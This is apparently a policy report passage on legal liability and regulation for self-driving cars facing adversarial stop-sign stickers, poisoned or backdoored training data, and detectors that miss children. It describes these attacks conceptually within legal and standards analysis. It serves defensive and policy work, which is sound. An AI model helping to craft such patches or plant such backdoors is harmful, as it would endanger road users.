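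A district without robotaxis avoids their mistakes, but if the cars injure 93% fewer pedestrians, its residents also miss out on safer streets. The benefits could therefore be unequal even with a perfectly fair detector. Waymo publishes its mileage for small areas of each city, and researchers could combine this with census data to see which communities the cars serve. But with only seven pedestrian injury crashes across five cities, they could not yet usefully compare pedestrian safety between neighbourhoods.

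## Who is liable when an attacked, poisoned or biased model causes a crash?

No court appears to have ruled on a crash caused by an adversarial input, a poisoned model or a biased detector. Lawyers would have to apply the general rules on product liability, negligence and insurance. Three hypothetical crashes show how those rules would work.

In the first crash, somebody sticks a crafted pattern on a stop sign. A driverless car fails to detect the sign, drives through the junction and injures a cyclist. In the second, a dishonest worker at an outside supplier plants a backdoor in the pictures that a carmaker uses to train its lane model. A patch of mud triggers the backdoor, and the car swerves across the road and injures an oncoming driver. In the third, which involves no attacker, a car detects a child too late and hits her. The maker's own tests had shown that its detector misses children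 more often than adults.

### Who pays first

An injured cyclist needs money long before experts agree on what a model got wrong. Britain has the simplest rule for this: under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle must compensate people injured in an accident that the vehicle causes while driving itself. Victims do not have to prove that the vehicle was defective or that anyone was careless. The vehicle need only have partly caused the accident, so the insurer could not refuse to pay the cyclist on the grounds that a vandal had doctored a road sign. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever is legally responsible, such as the carmaker or the vandal.

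The insurer can pay less if the injured person was careless, though courts expect less care from a child. A policy can exclude the policyholder's own injuries if they made forbidden changes to the software or skipped an update they should have known was critical to safety.

The British rule covers only vehicles that the government recognises as self-driving. If a car with driver assistance runs the doctored sign, the cyclist normally has to prove that the driver was negligent. That should be easy if the driver was looking at a phone, but harder if the driver was watching and had only a second to react. In that case, the cyclist might need to claim against the maker.

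Ordinary motor insurance produces a similar result in many EU countries. In Germany, a vehicle's registered keeper is liable for most injuries it causes, even without fault, and the injured person can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The insurer may then bring a product liability claim against the maker. In such countries, product liability often determines only whether the insurer or the maker bears the cost of compensating the victim.

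The United States has no national rule of this kind. The victim of a robotaxi crash would probably claim first from the operator and its insurer. If the crash involved a car using driver assistance, the driver's insurance usually pays first. But many states require coverage of only about $25,000 per injured person, so a badly injured victim has a strong reason to sue the maker as well.

### The EU's new directive

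The European Parliament and Council's *Liability for defective products* (Directive 2024/2853, 2024) replaces a 1985 law. Under both, a maker can be liable without having been careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud. A company that develops a product for its own use also counts as a manufacturer, so the directive covers a robotaxi operator that builds its own driving system, even if it never sells a car. Compensation covers medically recognised psychological harm. Member states cannot cap the manufacturer's liability, and a company cannot use an app's terms to limit what it owes an injured passenger.

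The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or first put into service after December 8, 2026. In May, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the date from December 9. Older cars stay under the old rules, but a car that later undergoes a "substantial modification" counts as a new product. A software update could qualify if it increases the risk and changes the car's performance in a way the maker did not foresee in its first risk assessment. Routine retraining that the maker planned for probably would not.

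Each member state has to write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve countries had drafts and seven had taken first steps. The other five, Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain, had made no known public progress. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). The German law covers software and AI systems from December 9, according to Nicolas's *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (2026). Some other countries may also have finished since the survey.

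If a country misses the deadline, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. Courts would apply existing national law, interpreting it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. Northern Ireland also has to implement the directive, as CMS's *Transposition Time Updates* notes, but the rest of the United Kingdom does not.

### The doctored stop sign

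Under Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. To decide this, courts must consider safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements. According to the recitals, which are explanatory notes that guide courts, a cybersecurity weakness can make a product defective.

A maker might argue that a sticker has nothing to do with cybersecurity, because the attacker never connects to the car's computer. The cyclist could avoid that argument by relying on the general test of expected safety. If a vandal had removed the sign, a court might not expect a driverless car to stop, because human drivers would have missed it too. But people can still read a sign with a crafted pattern on it, so the cyclist would argue that a car that replaces a driver must at least stop at signs that drivers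 can read. The maker would reply that nobody is entitled to perfect safety and that such attacks are rare. The case could then depend on whether an ordinary safeguard, such as a stored map of permanent signs, would have stopped the car.

If the court finds a defect, the vandal's part in the crash does not reduce what the maker owes the cyclist, because Article 13 rules out any reduction for the acts of a third party. The maker can still pursue the vandal under national law, but will recover money only if the vandal can be found and can pay.

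The cyclist may still be able to prove a defect without ever learning that there was a pattern, because a court must presume one if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary circumstances. The recitals give the example of an exploding glass bottle. A car that drives through a stop sign on a clear day is arguably similar, and the maker would then have to explain what happened.

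The cyclist can also ask for the car's records. Once the cyclist has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the maker fails to comply, the court presumes that the car was defective. The maker may have to compile existing data into a form the cyclist can understand. It is less clear whether a court could order a new experiment, such as rerunning the recorded scene without the pattern.

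A third presumption helps claimants when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the recitals give machine learning as an example. The claimant then has to show only that a defect is likely, or that the defect is a likely cause of the damage, and does not have to explain how the model works. Makers can try to rebut all of these presumptions.

### How a US court would treat the same sign

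US product liability is mostly state law. To prove a design defect, a claimant in many states has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. Some states, including California, also allow a claim that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. A negligence claim is about the maker's conduct. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would prevent, using a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

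B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss.

Suppose checking detections against a stored map would cost a maker $5 million. Suppose also that, over the fleet's life, there is a 1% chance that a doctored sign will cause a crash that does $20 million of harm. The expected benefit of the check is $200,000, so leaving it out would not be negligent. But the check also works when mud or a branch hides a sign. If it would prevent two such crashes, the benefit rises by $40 million. A claimant should therefore look for precautions that also prevent ordinary accidents.

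The maker could also argue that the vandal's crime was a superseding cause, an event so independent that it breaks the link between the maker's conduct and the injury. This argument usually fails if the crime is the danger the maker should have guarded against. But a maker does not have to make interference impossible. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), a woman died after taking a Tylenol capsule that somebody had filled with cyanide. Earlier poisonings had made such tampering foreseeable, but the packaging met federal requirements, and the court rejected the claim.

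States also divide damages differently. Suppose a jury values the cyclist's injuries at $1 million and holds the vandal 80% responsible and the maker 20%. In some states the maker would owe the cyclist only $200,000, while in others it could owe the full amount. States differ, too, on whether a jury may assign a share of responsibility to someone who caused harm on purpose. Under the EU directive, the maker would owe the full amount if its car was defective.

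### The poisoned dataset

The driver injured in the second crash can win a claim in the EU without proving that the model was poisoned. A car that swerves across the road because of some mud is less safe than the public is entitled to expect, whatever the underlying cause. Once a court has found one car defective, it can find others from the same production series defective without examining each one. That would matter a great deal if the model had a backdoor, because every car with the same weights would have it too.

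The carmaker is liable for defects in its components as well as its own work, but it may be unable to recover the money from its suppliers. Under the European Parliament and Council's directive, a company that supplies a trained model is a manufacturer of software, so the victim can sue it too. The same is probably not true of a company that supplies a dataset, because the recitals exclude information and the content of digital files from the definition of a product. A lawyer could argue that the training pictures are an intangible component of the car, but this argument looks weak because the pictures shape the model's weights and never become part of the car. To recover money from the dataset supplier, the carmaker would have to rely on their contract or on national law.

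A carmaker is even more exposed to liability when it uses a free model from a public repository. The directive does not apply to open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity. If a carmaker builds such a model into a car, the carmaker, not the developers, is liable for the model's defects.

Carmakers will find it hard to avoid liability by proving when the backdoor arrived. A maker can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. But this defence does not cover defects in software under the maker's control, including updates, or a lack of updates needed to keep the product safe. The maker is therefore still responsible for a poisoned update two years after the sale. A maker may owe less if the injured person owned the car and negligently failed to install an update that would have fixed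 the fault.

Time limits could protect the maker from liability if a backdoor stays dormant long enough. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the company placed the product on the market. If the car went on sale in 2027 and the trigger first appeared in 2038, the victim would be too late to claim, unless a substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

### When nobody could have found the fault

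The maker's most promising defence is that nobody could have discovered the defect. If it proves this, it is exempt from liability. The test is the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible while the car was on the market and under the maker's control, regardless of what the maker itself knew.

This defence could apply well to a backdoor, since a search for triggers can miss some kinds, such as a manoeuvre by other cars. A claimant would reply that the maker could have found the poisoned examples instead of the trigger, for example by having two people label the same pictures. The defence depends on whether discovery was possible, so the expense of the checks should not help the maker.

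Courts have also read the older version of the defence narrowly. In 2001 the English High Court heard claims from people who had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions. It held that the defence did not apply once the risk was known, even if no test could yet identify the infected bags. Germany's highest civil court took a similar view in 1995 in a case about an exploding mineral-water bottle. If courts apply this reasoning to the new directive, carmakers will probably lose the defence for backdoors, since researchers demonstrated one in a road-sign detector in 2017.

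The result may also depend on the country, because member states can exclude the defence. According to Reed Smith, Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

In the United States, the second crash raises the question of what kind of defect a backdoor is. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and a claimant can prove one without proposing an alternative design. The injured driver would argue that the maker intended to train on correct labels, so the poisoned weights were a manufacturing error. The maker would answer that every car left the factory exactly as designed. Both positions are reasonable, and courts do not appear to have settled the matter.

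US precedents are more mixed on whether a dataset is a product. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to treat a mushroom guide as a product after two readers ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which earlier decisions had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. A set of labelled lane pictures seems more like a chart than a book.

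### The child whom the detector missed

The child's family would not have to prove bias. Children are a normal part of traffic, so the public is entitled to expect a car to detect them, and a car that detects them poorly could be defective even if it detected adults just as poorly. The maker's tests would be useful evidence, and the family could ask for them under the EU's disclosure rules. Showing that a rival's detector finds more children would not be enough, because under the directive the existence of a better product does not by itself make another one defective.

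Causation is harder to prove. A miss rate from thousands of pictures does not show when this car detected this child. The car's records might, but even if they show a delay, the family has to prove that earlier detection would have avoided or reduced the injury. EU law also makes causation easier to prove if the court has already found late detection of children to be a defect. The court then presumes a causal link when the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, as it is when a car hits a child.

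A case built on the gap between adults and children would be weaker than one built on poor detection of children. If the records are missing, a claimant might use average miss rates to estimate how likely it is that the gap caused the miss:

probability = (miss rate for children − miss rate for adults) ÷ miss rate for children

For the eight public detectors that Li and colleagues tested, the averages were 43.89% and 23.75%, which gives a probability of 46%. A civil claimant in the United States usually has to show more than 50%. The probability is 76% for Faster R-CNN but only 25% for CSP, so the same argument would succeed only against Faster R-CNN. The calculation also assumes that the test pictures resemble the crash, which a maker would certainly dispute.

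The maker's knowledge would matter more in a US court. It would support a negligence claim, and a jury might add punitive damages if it believed the company had consciously ignored the danger. The comparison of costs also favours the child's claim more than that of the cyclist in the first crash, because cars encounter children every day.

### Does published research make a risk foreseeable?

Published research can count against a carmaker even if nobody at the company has read it. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an asbestos case, a US appeals court held manufacturers to the knowledge of an expert in their field and expected them to keep up with scientific discoveries. In the EU, the research must also be accessible. In 1997, an adviser to the EU's top court gave an example of inaccessible research, a paper by a researcher in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Most research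 on attacks and detection gaps is in English and free online, so a carmaker could hardly claim it was inaccessible.

However, proving that a risk exists does not prove that it is large. The evidence on children is the strongest, because studies in 2019 and 2025 found the same gap with different detectors. A maker that had never checked its own detector for this gap would have little excuse. For doctored signs, makers can point to the 2024 tests on four production cars, in which 28 of 30 combinations never worked. The two that worked would help a claimant whose crash involved that model of car, but the researchers did not name it. Research shows that poisoning attacks are possible but gives no rate for real fleets.

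US law can give companies a reason not to test their models for bias. If a test reveals a gap between children and adults, a claimant's lawyer can show the results to a jury, whereas a company that never ran the test can deny having known. The EU's objective standard removes much of this advantage because a maker that avoids testing cannot use ignorance as a defence.

### What the Tesla verdict means for driverless cars

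*Benavides v. Tesla*, the best-known US verdict on driving software, did not involve an attack, poisoned data or bias. 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises the case. In April 2019, George McGee was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in Florida when he bent down to pick up his phone. His Model S ran a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

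The families argued that Tesla's design let drivers misuse Autopilot and that the company had not warned them adequately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible. It awarded about $43 million in compensation from Tesla, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

Tesla's appeal was still pending in July 2026, and no later ruling appears to be public. On July 9 the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia filed a brief supporting Tesla, asking the court to cancel the judgment or cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. They argue that excessive awards discourage useful innovation and that the trial court should have applied Florida's three-to-one cap. Applied to Tesla's $43 million, the cap would reduce the punitive damages to $129 million and the total to $172 million. Tesla's $43 million is a third of the victims' losses, which the jury put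 at about $130 million. A cap based on the full losses would be about $390 million, well above the existing punitive award.

The verdict shows that a jury may hold a maker partly responsible even when the driver was plainly not watching the road. It does not bind other courts, and it includes no finding about driverless cars. The families' case depended on how a human would use the system. A driverless car has no driver to warn or monitor, so a claimant would have to show that the driving itself was defective or careless. But there would also be no driver to take two-thirds of the blame. If the losses were the same and nobody else was at fault, the company would owe about $130 million in compensation instead of $43 million.

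A Florida bill would have allowed punitive damages against makers of advanced driver-assistance systems only in specified circumstances. It failed in committee in March 2026, but legislators can reintroduce it.

### Could a detection gap support a discrimination claim?

Discrimination law is a poor fit for unequal detection, which people sometimes describe as discrimination. The EU's product liability directive does not compensate people for discrimination alone, so someone who learns that a car detects people like them less reliably has no claim under it until the car injures them, damages their property or corrupts their data.

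Britain's Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination, which means applying the same practice to everyone when it puts one group at a particular disadvantage without good justification. However, the rules for businesses protect people who want to use a service, and a pedestrian is not seeking one from the robotaxi company. The protection against age discrimination in services also excludes people under 18, so children could not rely on it even as passengers.

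American law has similar gaps. A federal statute from 1866 prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, but a claimant has to prove intent, and a pedestrian has no contract with the carmaker. The Americans with Disabilities Act could help a wheelchair user if a robotaxi service refuses to carry them, but it would probably help less if a car fails to detect them at a crossing.

Researchers have found large gaps for children, but these laws give children little protection from age discrimination in these settings. The laws protect much more strongly against racial discrimination, but the evidence of a skin-tone gap is weak.

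A claim against a public body may be more promising. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in England ruled against South Wales Police partly because the force had not done enough to check whether its facial-recognition software was biased by race or sex. The claimant, Ed Bridges, did not have to prove that the software was biased. A city that bought driverless buses without asking about detection rates could face a similar challenge. The court could declare the decision unlawful, but that would not compensate an injured pedestrian.

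### What the attacker owes

A person who tampers with a sign to cause a crash is liable to the victims in any of these legal systems. But finding the attacker and collecting the money is difficult, so claims are more likely to be against insurers and makers.

Criminal law also covers much of this conduct. In Britain, interfering with a traffic sign is an offence if the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person, and the maximum sentence is seven years in prison. A pattern designed to hide a sign from cars may look like harmless graffiti, but the court also considers what the accused knew. Someone who designed the pattern for that purpose would therefore struggle to argue that the danger was not obvious.

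It is less certain that fooling a car with a sticker is a computer crime in the United States. In *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking?* (2018), Ryan Calo and colleagues found that the federal anti-hacking statute does not clearly cover someone who fools a machine's sensors without breaking into it. Data poisoning fits the statute better if an outsider breaks into a supplier's computers. A labeller who has permission to edit the files is a harder case, and prosecutors might use fraud or sabotage laws instead.

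People who interfere with self-driving cars may face few consequences when nobody gets hurt, as a recent case in Denver shows. Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* that police link one man to about 30 incidents since Waymo's service began there in September. He blocks the cars, traps them with traffic cones and throws eggs at them. In November the district attorney's office declined to bring charges. According to Tangermann, its spokesman said the office did not believe a crime had taken place because there had been no damage.

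That decision may not be final. The spokesman also said the office was collecting evidence of possible damage and would work with the city's lawyers to find a way to stop the man, whom the authorities had not publicly identified. Waymo estimated its costs at about $2,000, which could include repairs, cleaning and lost fares. As of December 3, it was unclear whether the police could charge him.

The cars in Denver correctly recognised real cones and stopped, as their designers intended. The prosecutors relied on the lack of damage, so their reasoning would not protect someone whose doctored sign caused a car to injure a cyclist. It might protect someone whose fake sign only made robotaxis stop for no reason, unless prosecutors charged a different offence, such as obstructing a road.

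## What must makers show regulators about attacks, data and bias?

Courts deal with a faulty model after a crash, but regulators can act earlier, when a maker wants to put the car on the road. No major regime appears to require carmakers to do all three of these things: test against adversarial inputs, account for where their training data came from, and report how well their cars perform for different groups of road users. The EU's AI Act covers all three to some extent, but its detailed requirements do not apply directly to cars.

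| Rules | Test against crafted inputs? | Account for the origin of training data? | Report performance by group? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving (Regulation 185, GTR 26) | No set test; the maker's safety argument should cover foreseeable hazards | Apparently no explicit duty | Apparently not; draft guidance calls for varied road users in tests |
| UN Regulation 155 (cybersecurity) | Makers must assess and test for security risks, but a sticker is a borderline case | Only as part of managing supplier risks | No |
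| UN Regulation 156 (software updates) | No | No; makers track software versions | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes for most high-risk systems, but not directly for cars | Yes for most high-risk systems, but not directly for cars | Partly, and not directly for cars |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | No explicit duty; detailed rules unfinished | No explicit duty; detailed rules unfinished | No explicit duty; detailed rules unfinished |
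| US federal rules | No; voluntary guidance mentions altered signs | No | No; one braking test uses a child dummy |
| China's draft standard | Not in the ministry's outline, which promises standard test scenarios | Not in the ministry's outline | Not in the ministry's outline |

### The UN rules on automated driving

On June 24, 2026, the UN forum for vehicle standards voted for the first global rules on automated driving systems. The rules cover Level 3 and above, so driver assistance falls under separate rules. According to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026), the forum passed identical requirements in two votes because its members belong to two different treaties.

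Regulation No. 185 belongs to a 1958 treaty whose members include the EU, Japan and Britain. Once one member country approves a car, the maker can sell it in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 belongs to a 1998 treaty that also includes the United States, China and Canada. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) calls GTRs "non-binding templates" that each country may write into its own law.

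Regulation 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated July 30, the United Nations (2026) said the regulation will take effect unless more than a fifth of the treaty's 62 members, meaning at least 13, object within six months. That is unlikely after a unanimous vote, so the regulation should take effect at the end of January 2027.

Under both sets of rules, a maker needs an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the cars leave service. It must also write a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is acceptably safe, supported by evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads. After launch, the maker must monitor its cars and report serious events to the authorities.

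The draft GTR's performance requirements for an automated driving system (ADS) are broad. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft as saying that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision" and that the system "shall detect and respond to objects and events" that matter to its driving. These requirements would cover a doctored stop sign or a child at the kerb, but they don't specify an acceptable miss rate or a number of test runs. The forum's March session report, reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), confirms that the rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria" than on the safety case, the management system and monitoring.

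A maker could therefore list adversarial patches among its hazards and present tests against them, or it could leave them out and wait for the authority to object. Authorities can also run confirmatory tests. Draft guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would let them test the system at or beyond the limits of the conditions it was designed for. An authority could probably include a doctored sign in its track tests, but it doesn't seem to be required to do so.

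The draft guidance also contains the closest thing to a rule on bias: people who take part in tests as pedestrians or other road users should show a "sufficiently broad range of real-world behaviours and characteristics". It encourages makers to explain how they chose the number of participants. A maker could follow this advice by including children and wheelchair users but still report one combined result for everybody.

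Monitoring after launch may also miss a gap. SAE has proposed judging whether a performance problem is an unreasonable risk by how often it occurs and how severe it is. A car that often fails to detect wheelchair users would still have few recorded failures, because it encounters few wheelchair users.

### How careful is a competent and careful driver?

An automated system must be at least as safe as "a competent and careful human driver". This standard could be strict or lenient about attacks, depending on how a maker applies it. Under the draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, makers can compare their system with a model of a reference driver or with expected behaviour, and neither approach is presumed better.

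Overall crash rates can hide a car's weakness to doctored signs. Suppose competent drivers have one injury crash per million miles and a maker's cars have 0.5. If doctored signs cause one more injury crash every 100 million miles, the cars' rate rises to 0.51, and they still look almost twice as safe as the drivers. Comparing behaviour in particular situations can expose the weakness. A competent driver stops at a stop sign with some graffiti on it, so a car that drives through fails the comparison, however rare such signs are.

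Overall crash rates can also hide unequal risk. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, list "risk transfer despite net risk reduction" among the reasons "safer than a human driver" is too crude a measure. To check whether risk has shifted between groups, a maker could compare its cars with careful drivers separately for children and for adults, although the rules do not seem to require this.

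### What the UN is writing about machine learning

The forum's members know that these rules leave questions about trained models unanswered. In 2025 Britain and Germany proposed a working group on AI in vehicles. In their proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, they warned that approval authorities "lack a frame of reference for auditing such development processes". An authority that cannot judge how a maker trained its model will struggle to notice gaps in the safety case.

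By April 2026 the group had a draft catalogue of 23 risks. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers data poisoning, insufficient test coverage and distribution shift, in which cars encounter conditions unlike those in their training data. At an earlier meeting, members had asked for changes to address bias. Britain also proposed adding risks from AI suppliers, which would include backdoored models.

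The catalogue feeds into a reference document that describes possible ways to manage each risk but makes none of them compulsory. The group has until June 2027 to submit a formal version. Some members want to go slowly. GlobalAutoRegs' *Artificial Intelligence informal group status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in January 2026 Canada's representative encouraged experts "not to consider regulation mature enough".

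Two proposals from October 2026 would go further. The Netherlands suggested an audited management system for AI, covering the life of the training data as well as the model. This would come closest to requiring makers to account for where their data came from. The Dutch also want makers to be able to update a model under this system without a new approval each time, which would make the quality of the audits very important. Japan proposed a review of end-to-end driving models because investigators may be unable to tell why such a model made a mistake, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Any resulting changes are some way off, as the timetable for amending Regulation 185 and GTR 26 allows until January 2028 for drafts and January 2029 for final proposals, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

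### Is a sticker on a sign a cyberattack?

UN Regulation 155 requires makers to run an audited cybersecurity management system, assess the risks to each vehicle type and test their security measures before approval. It has applied to all new cars sold in the EU since July 2024. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from cyber threats to a vehicle's electrical or electronic components.

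As in a liability case, a maker could argue that a sticker on a stop sign falls outside this definition. However, the regulation's list of threats includes tampering with the information a sensor collects, for example by holding a magnet near a gearbox sensor, which requires no network connection or malicious code. The maker could reply that the magnet acts on the car while the sticker changes only the sign. But makers must also consider relevant risks that are not on the list, and published research has made the sticker attack well known.

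A sticker probably belongs in the risk assessment, but including it does little to help the regulator, because the maker can rate the risk as low and there is no set test to prove that rating wrong. False lidar echoes are a clearer case because they feed a false signal directly into a sensor. A break-in at a maker's data centre that altered training pictures would probably count too, because the management system has to cover development and suppliers.

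Regulation 156 requires makers to protect software updates from tampering, record which software each type of vehicle runs, and check whether an update affects anything the authority approved. These measures protect a model's weights on the way to the car, but they do not address a backdoor already in the weights.

It is also hard to say when retraining changes a model enough to need a new approval. Earlier UN guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that AI updates should not "significantly modify certified functions without resuming certification". Engineers can point to the functions they changed in programmed software. Retraining, however, may alter millions of weights, and a maker can only find out through testing whether the car behaves almost as before or responds differently in one rare situation that matters.

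### How far the EU's AI Act reaches

The AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate protection against "data poisoning" and "adversarial examples". Their developers must document where the training data came from and examine it for possible bias. Where appropriate, the instructions must state how well the system performs for particular groups of people on whom it is meant to be used. This arguably excludes pedestrians, because carmakers do not intend their systems to be used "on" people who cross the road.

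However, Article 2 excludes cars from almost all of this. Vehicles already have their own approval laws, and the Act leaves the details to them. When the European Commission writes new vehicle rules for AI safety components, the Act's requirements for high-risk systems "shall be taken into account". This binds the Commission, not carmakers, and gives it a good deal of freedom.

The EU has since worked on an amendment meant to simplify how companies apply the Act. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) records the outcome of the Parliament's first reading in June 2026. The amendment also changes the EU's aviation safety law but not its vehicle-approval laws, so it is unlikely to have brought cars under the Act's full duties.

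For now, makers of fully automated vehicles get EU approval under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). Like the UN rules, it requires a safety management system, tests and reports on cars in use. It also requires that, if some risk to human life is unavoidable, the car must act, in the words of Comenius Blog's *Top priority* (2024), "without any bias or discrimination based on the personal characteristics of individuals". That rule would stop a maker from programming a car to protect younger people ahead of older ones. It does not deal with a detector that misses children, because the car cannot take account of people it has not detected.

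### Britain

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for deciding which vehicles may drive themselves. The principles must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and for safer roads overall. Much of the system still depends on further legislation. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expected Britain to draw on the UN rules for technical approval and add its own licensing and supervision of cars in use.

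The Act does not require makers to report detection rates by group. Before it passed, the country's Law Commissions considered "equity in the distribution of risk" in a joint report, so the government could still address the subject in the safety principles. Under the Act, operators of automated taxis and buses must report on how they meet the needs of older and disabled passengers, but not those of pedestrians.

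Britain may get more from the Act's rules on honesty. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds safety information that the regulator has required. If the regulator asked for miss rates for children, a maker could not hide a bad result without breaking the law, but the regulator would first have to think of asking for them.

### The United States

American makers certify for themselves that a car meets federal safety standards. They do not need federal approval before selling it, but NHTSA can act later if it finds a problem. No federal safety standard specifically covers automated driving. US law requires federal standards to be specific and objective, which makes it hard to adopt a flexible safety case as one. Sidley considers it almost certain that the United States will not copy the UN text into its regulations.

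The United States still has to respond to GTR 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country in the 1998 treaty is expected to start its own process for adopting a new regulation, in whole or in part, and to explain in writing if it decides it cannot. Meanwhile, federal policy has leaned towards fewer rules. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) found that NHTSA and the federal truck regulator "continued to pursue regulatory relief" in the first half of the year.

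NHTSA's voluntary 2022 cybersecurity guidance addresses adversarial inputs more directly than most binding rules do. It advises makers to consider altered road signs, blinded cameras, false lidar signals and inputs that make a trained model detect something that isn't there. The agency is now updating its separate guidance on automated driving. None of the 15 possible chapters it has listed is named after cybersecurity, training data or bias, although the chapters on safety cases and testing could cover them. The public can comment until July 2027.

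Federal crash reporting gives NHTSA some information about cars in use. Operators have to report certain crashes, and the form records whether the car hit a pedestrian. The form has no field for the pedestrian's age, so age appears only if the operator mentions it in the written account. In 2026 NHTSA asked to continue the reporting for another three years with "streamlined reporting requirements".

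Recalls are NHTSA's strongest power. A maker must recall its cars if they have a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety, whether the cause is a programming error, poisoned data or too few pictures of children in the training data. Waymo's recall over school buses shows that NHTSA treats bad driving decisions as defects. But a recall requires evidence of a problem, and a backdoor produces none until somebody triggers it.

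A US Commerce Department rule comes closest to requiring a check on where training data comes from. From the 2027 model year, it bans automated driving software from suppliers with certain links to China or Russia. The rule concerns who developed the software, so a maker could comply without knowing who labelled its training images.

States control whether driverless cars may use their roads. California can limit or suspend a company's permit, as it did when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Its permit rules have also required companies to certify that their cars meet industry standards for defending against cyberattacks and false commands, but people disagree about whether a sticker meant to fool a car counts as a cyberattack. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, aims to replace state rules with a clearer federal system.

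### China

China helped to write GTR 26 and is preparing a compulsory national standard based on it. By June 2026 the industry ministry had finished the draft and was seeking final approval, according to TMTPost's *中国牵头制定的联合国自动驾驶系统全球技术法规获批发布*. The draft sets separate requirements for Level 3 and Level 4 systems and adds standardised test scenarios to the UN's mix of simulation, track and road tests. The ministry's outline does not mention adversarial inputs, training data or results by group.

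China also has compulsory standards for vehicle cybersecurity and software updates, which began to apply to new types of car in January 2026. They cover much the same topics as Regulations 155 and 156.

China's driving standard could test for attacks and bias more directly than the UN rules do, if officials chose to include them. A scenario that every maker has to pass could contain a defaced sign, or a child who steps out from behind a van. Using the same scenario for every maker would also make their results easier to compare.

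### Between safety and security standards

Engineers follow industry standards that are more detailed than most of these laws. The standards are voluntary unless a law or a customer's contract makes them binding. GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Reference Document for the use of Artificial Intelligence* shows that the UN's AI group has drawn on several of them in its reference document.

ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian in low sun. Engineers look for the conditions that trigger such failures, reduce the failures they know about, and test for unknown ones. A detector that misses children is a good example of this kind of hazard.

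Under ISO/SAE 21434, which covers cybersecurity, engineers list what an attacker might do, then rate the harm each attack could cause and how feasible it is, for example by the time, skill and equipment it would take. The list could include a false lidar echo or a break-in at a data supplier.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, adds advice specific to machine learning and, of the three, gives the most help with training data. It covers the whole life of a model and its data, including whether a dataset represents the conditions in which the car will drive. A maker that follows it should at least have considered, for example, whether its images include enough children. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish with less agreement than a full international standard needs.

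Responsibility for crafted patterns is split between the safety and security standards. ISO 21448, the safety standard, applies when a detector misses a stop sign because mud hides part of it, but it leaves the same failure to the security standard when somebody causes it deliberately by sticking a pattern on the sign. The security team's usual tools, such as encryption and access controls, cannot protect a sign that anyone can reach. The remedy is a better detector or a stored map, and the safety team is responsible for both.

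The two teams also think about probability differently. A safety engineer might accept that a pattern of dirt makes the detector fail if the pattern occurs on only one sign in ten million. An attacker can compute that pattern and print it on a sticker, however rarely it occurs by chance. If each team assumes the other has dealt with the sticker, neither will test it.

### Flexible arguments or fixed tests?

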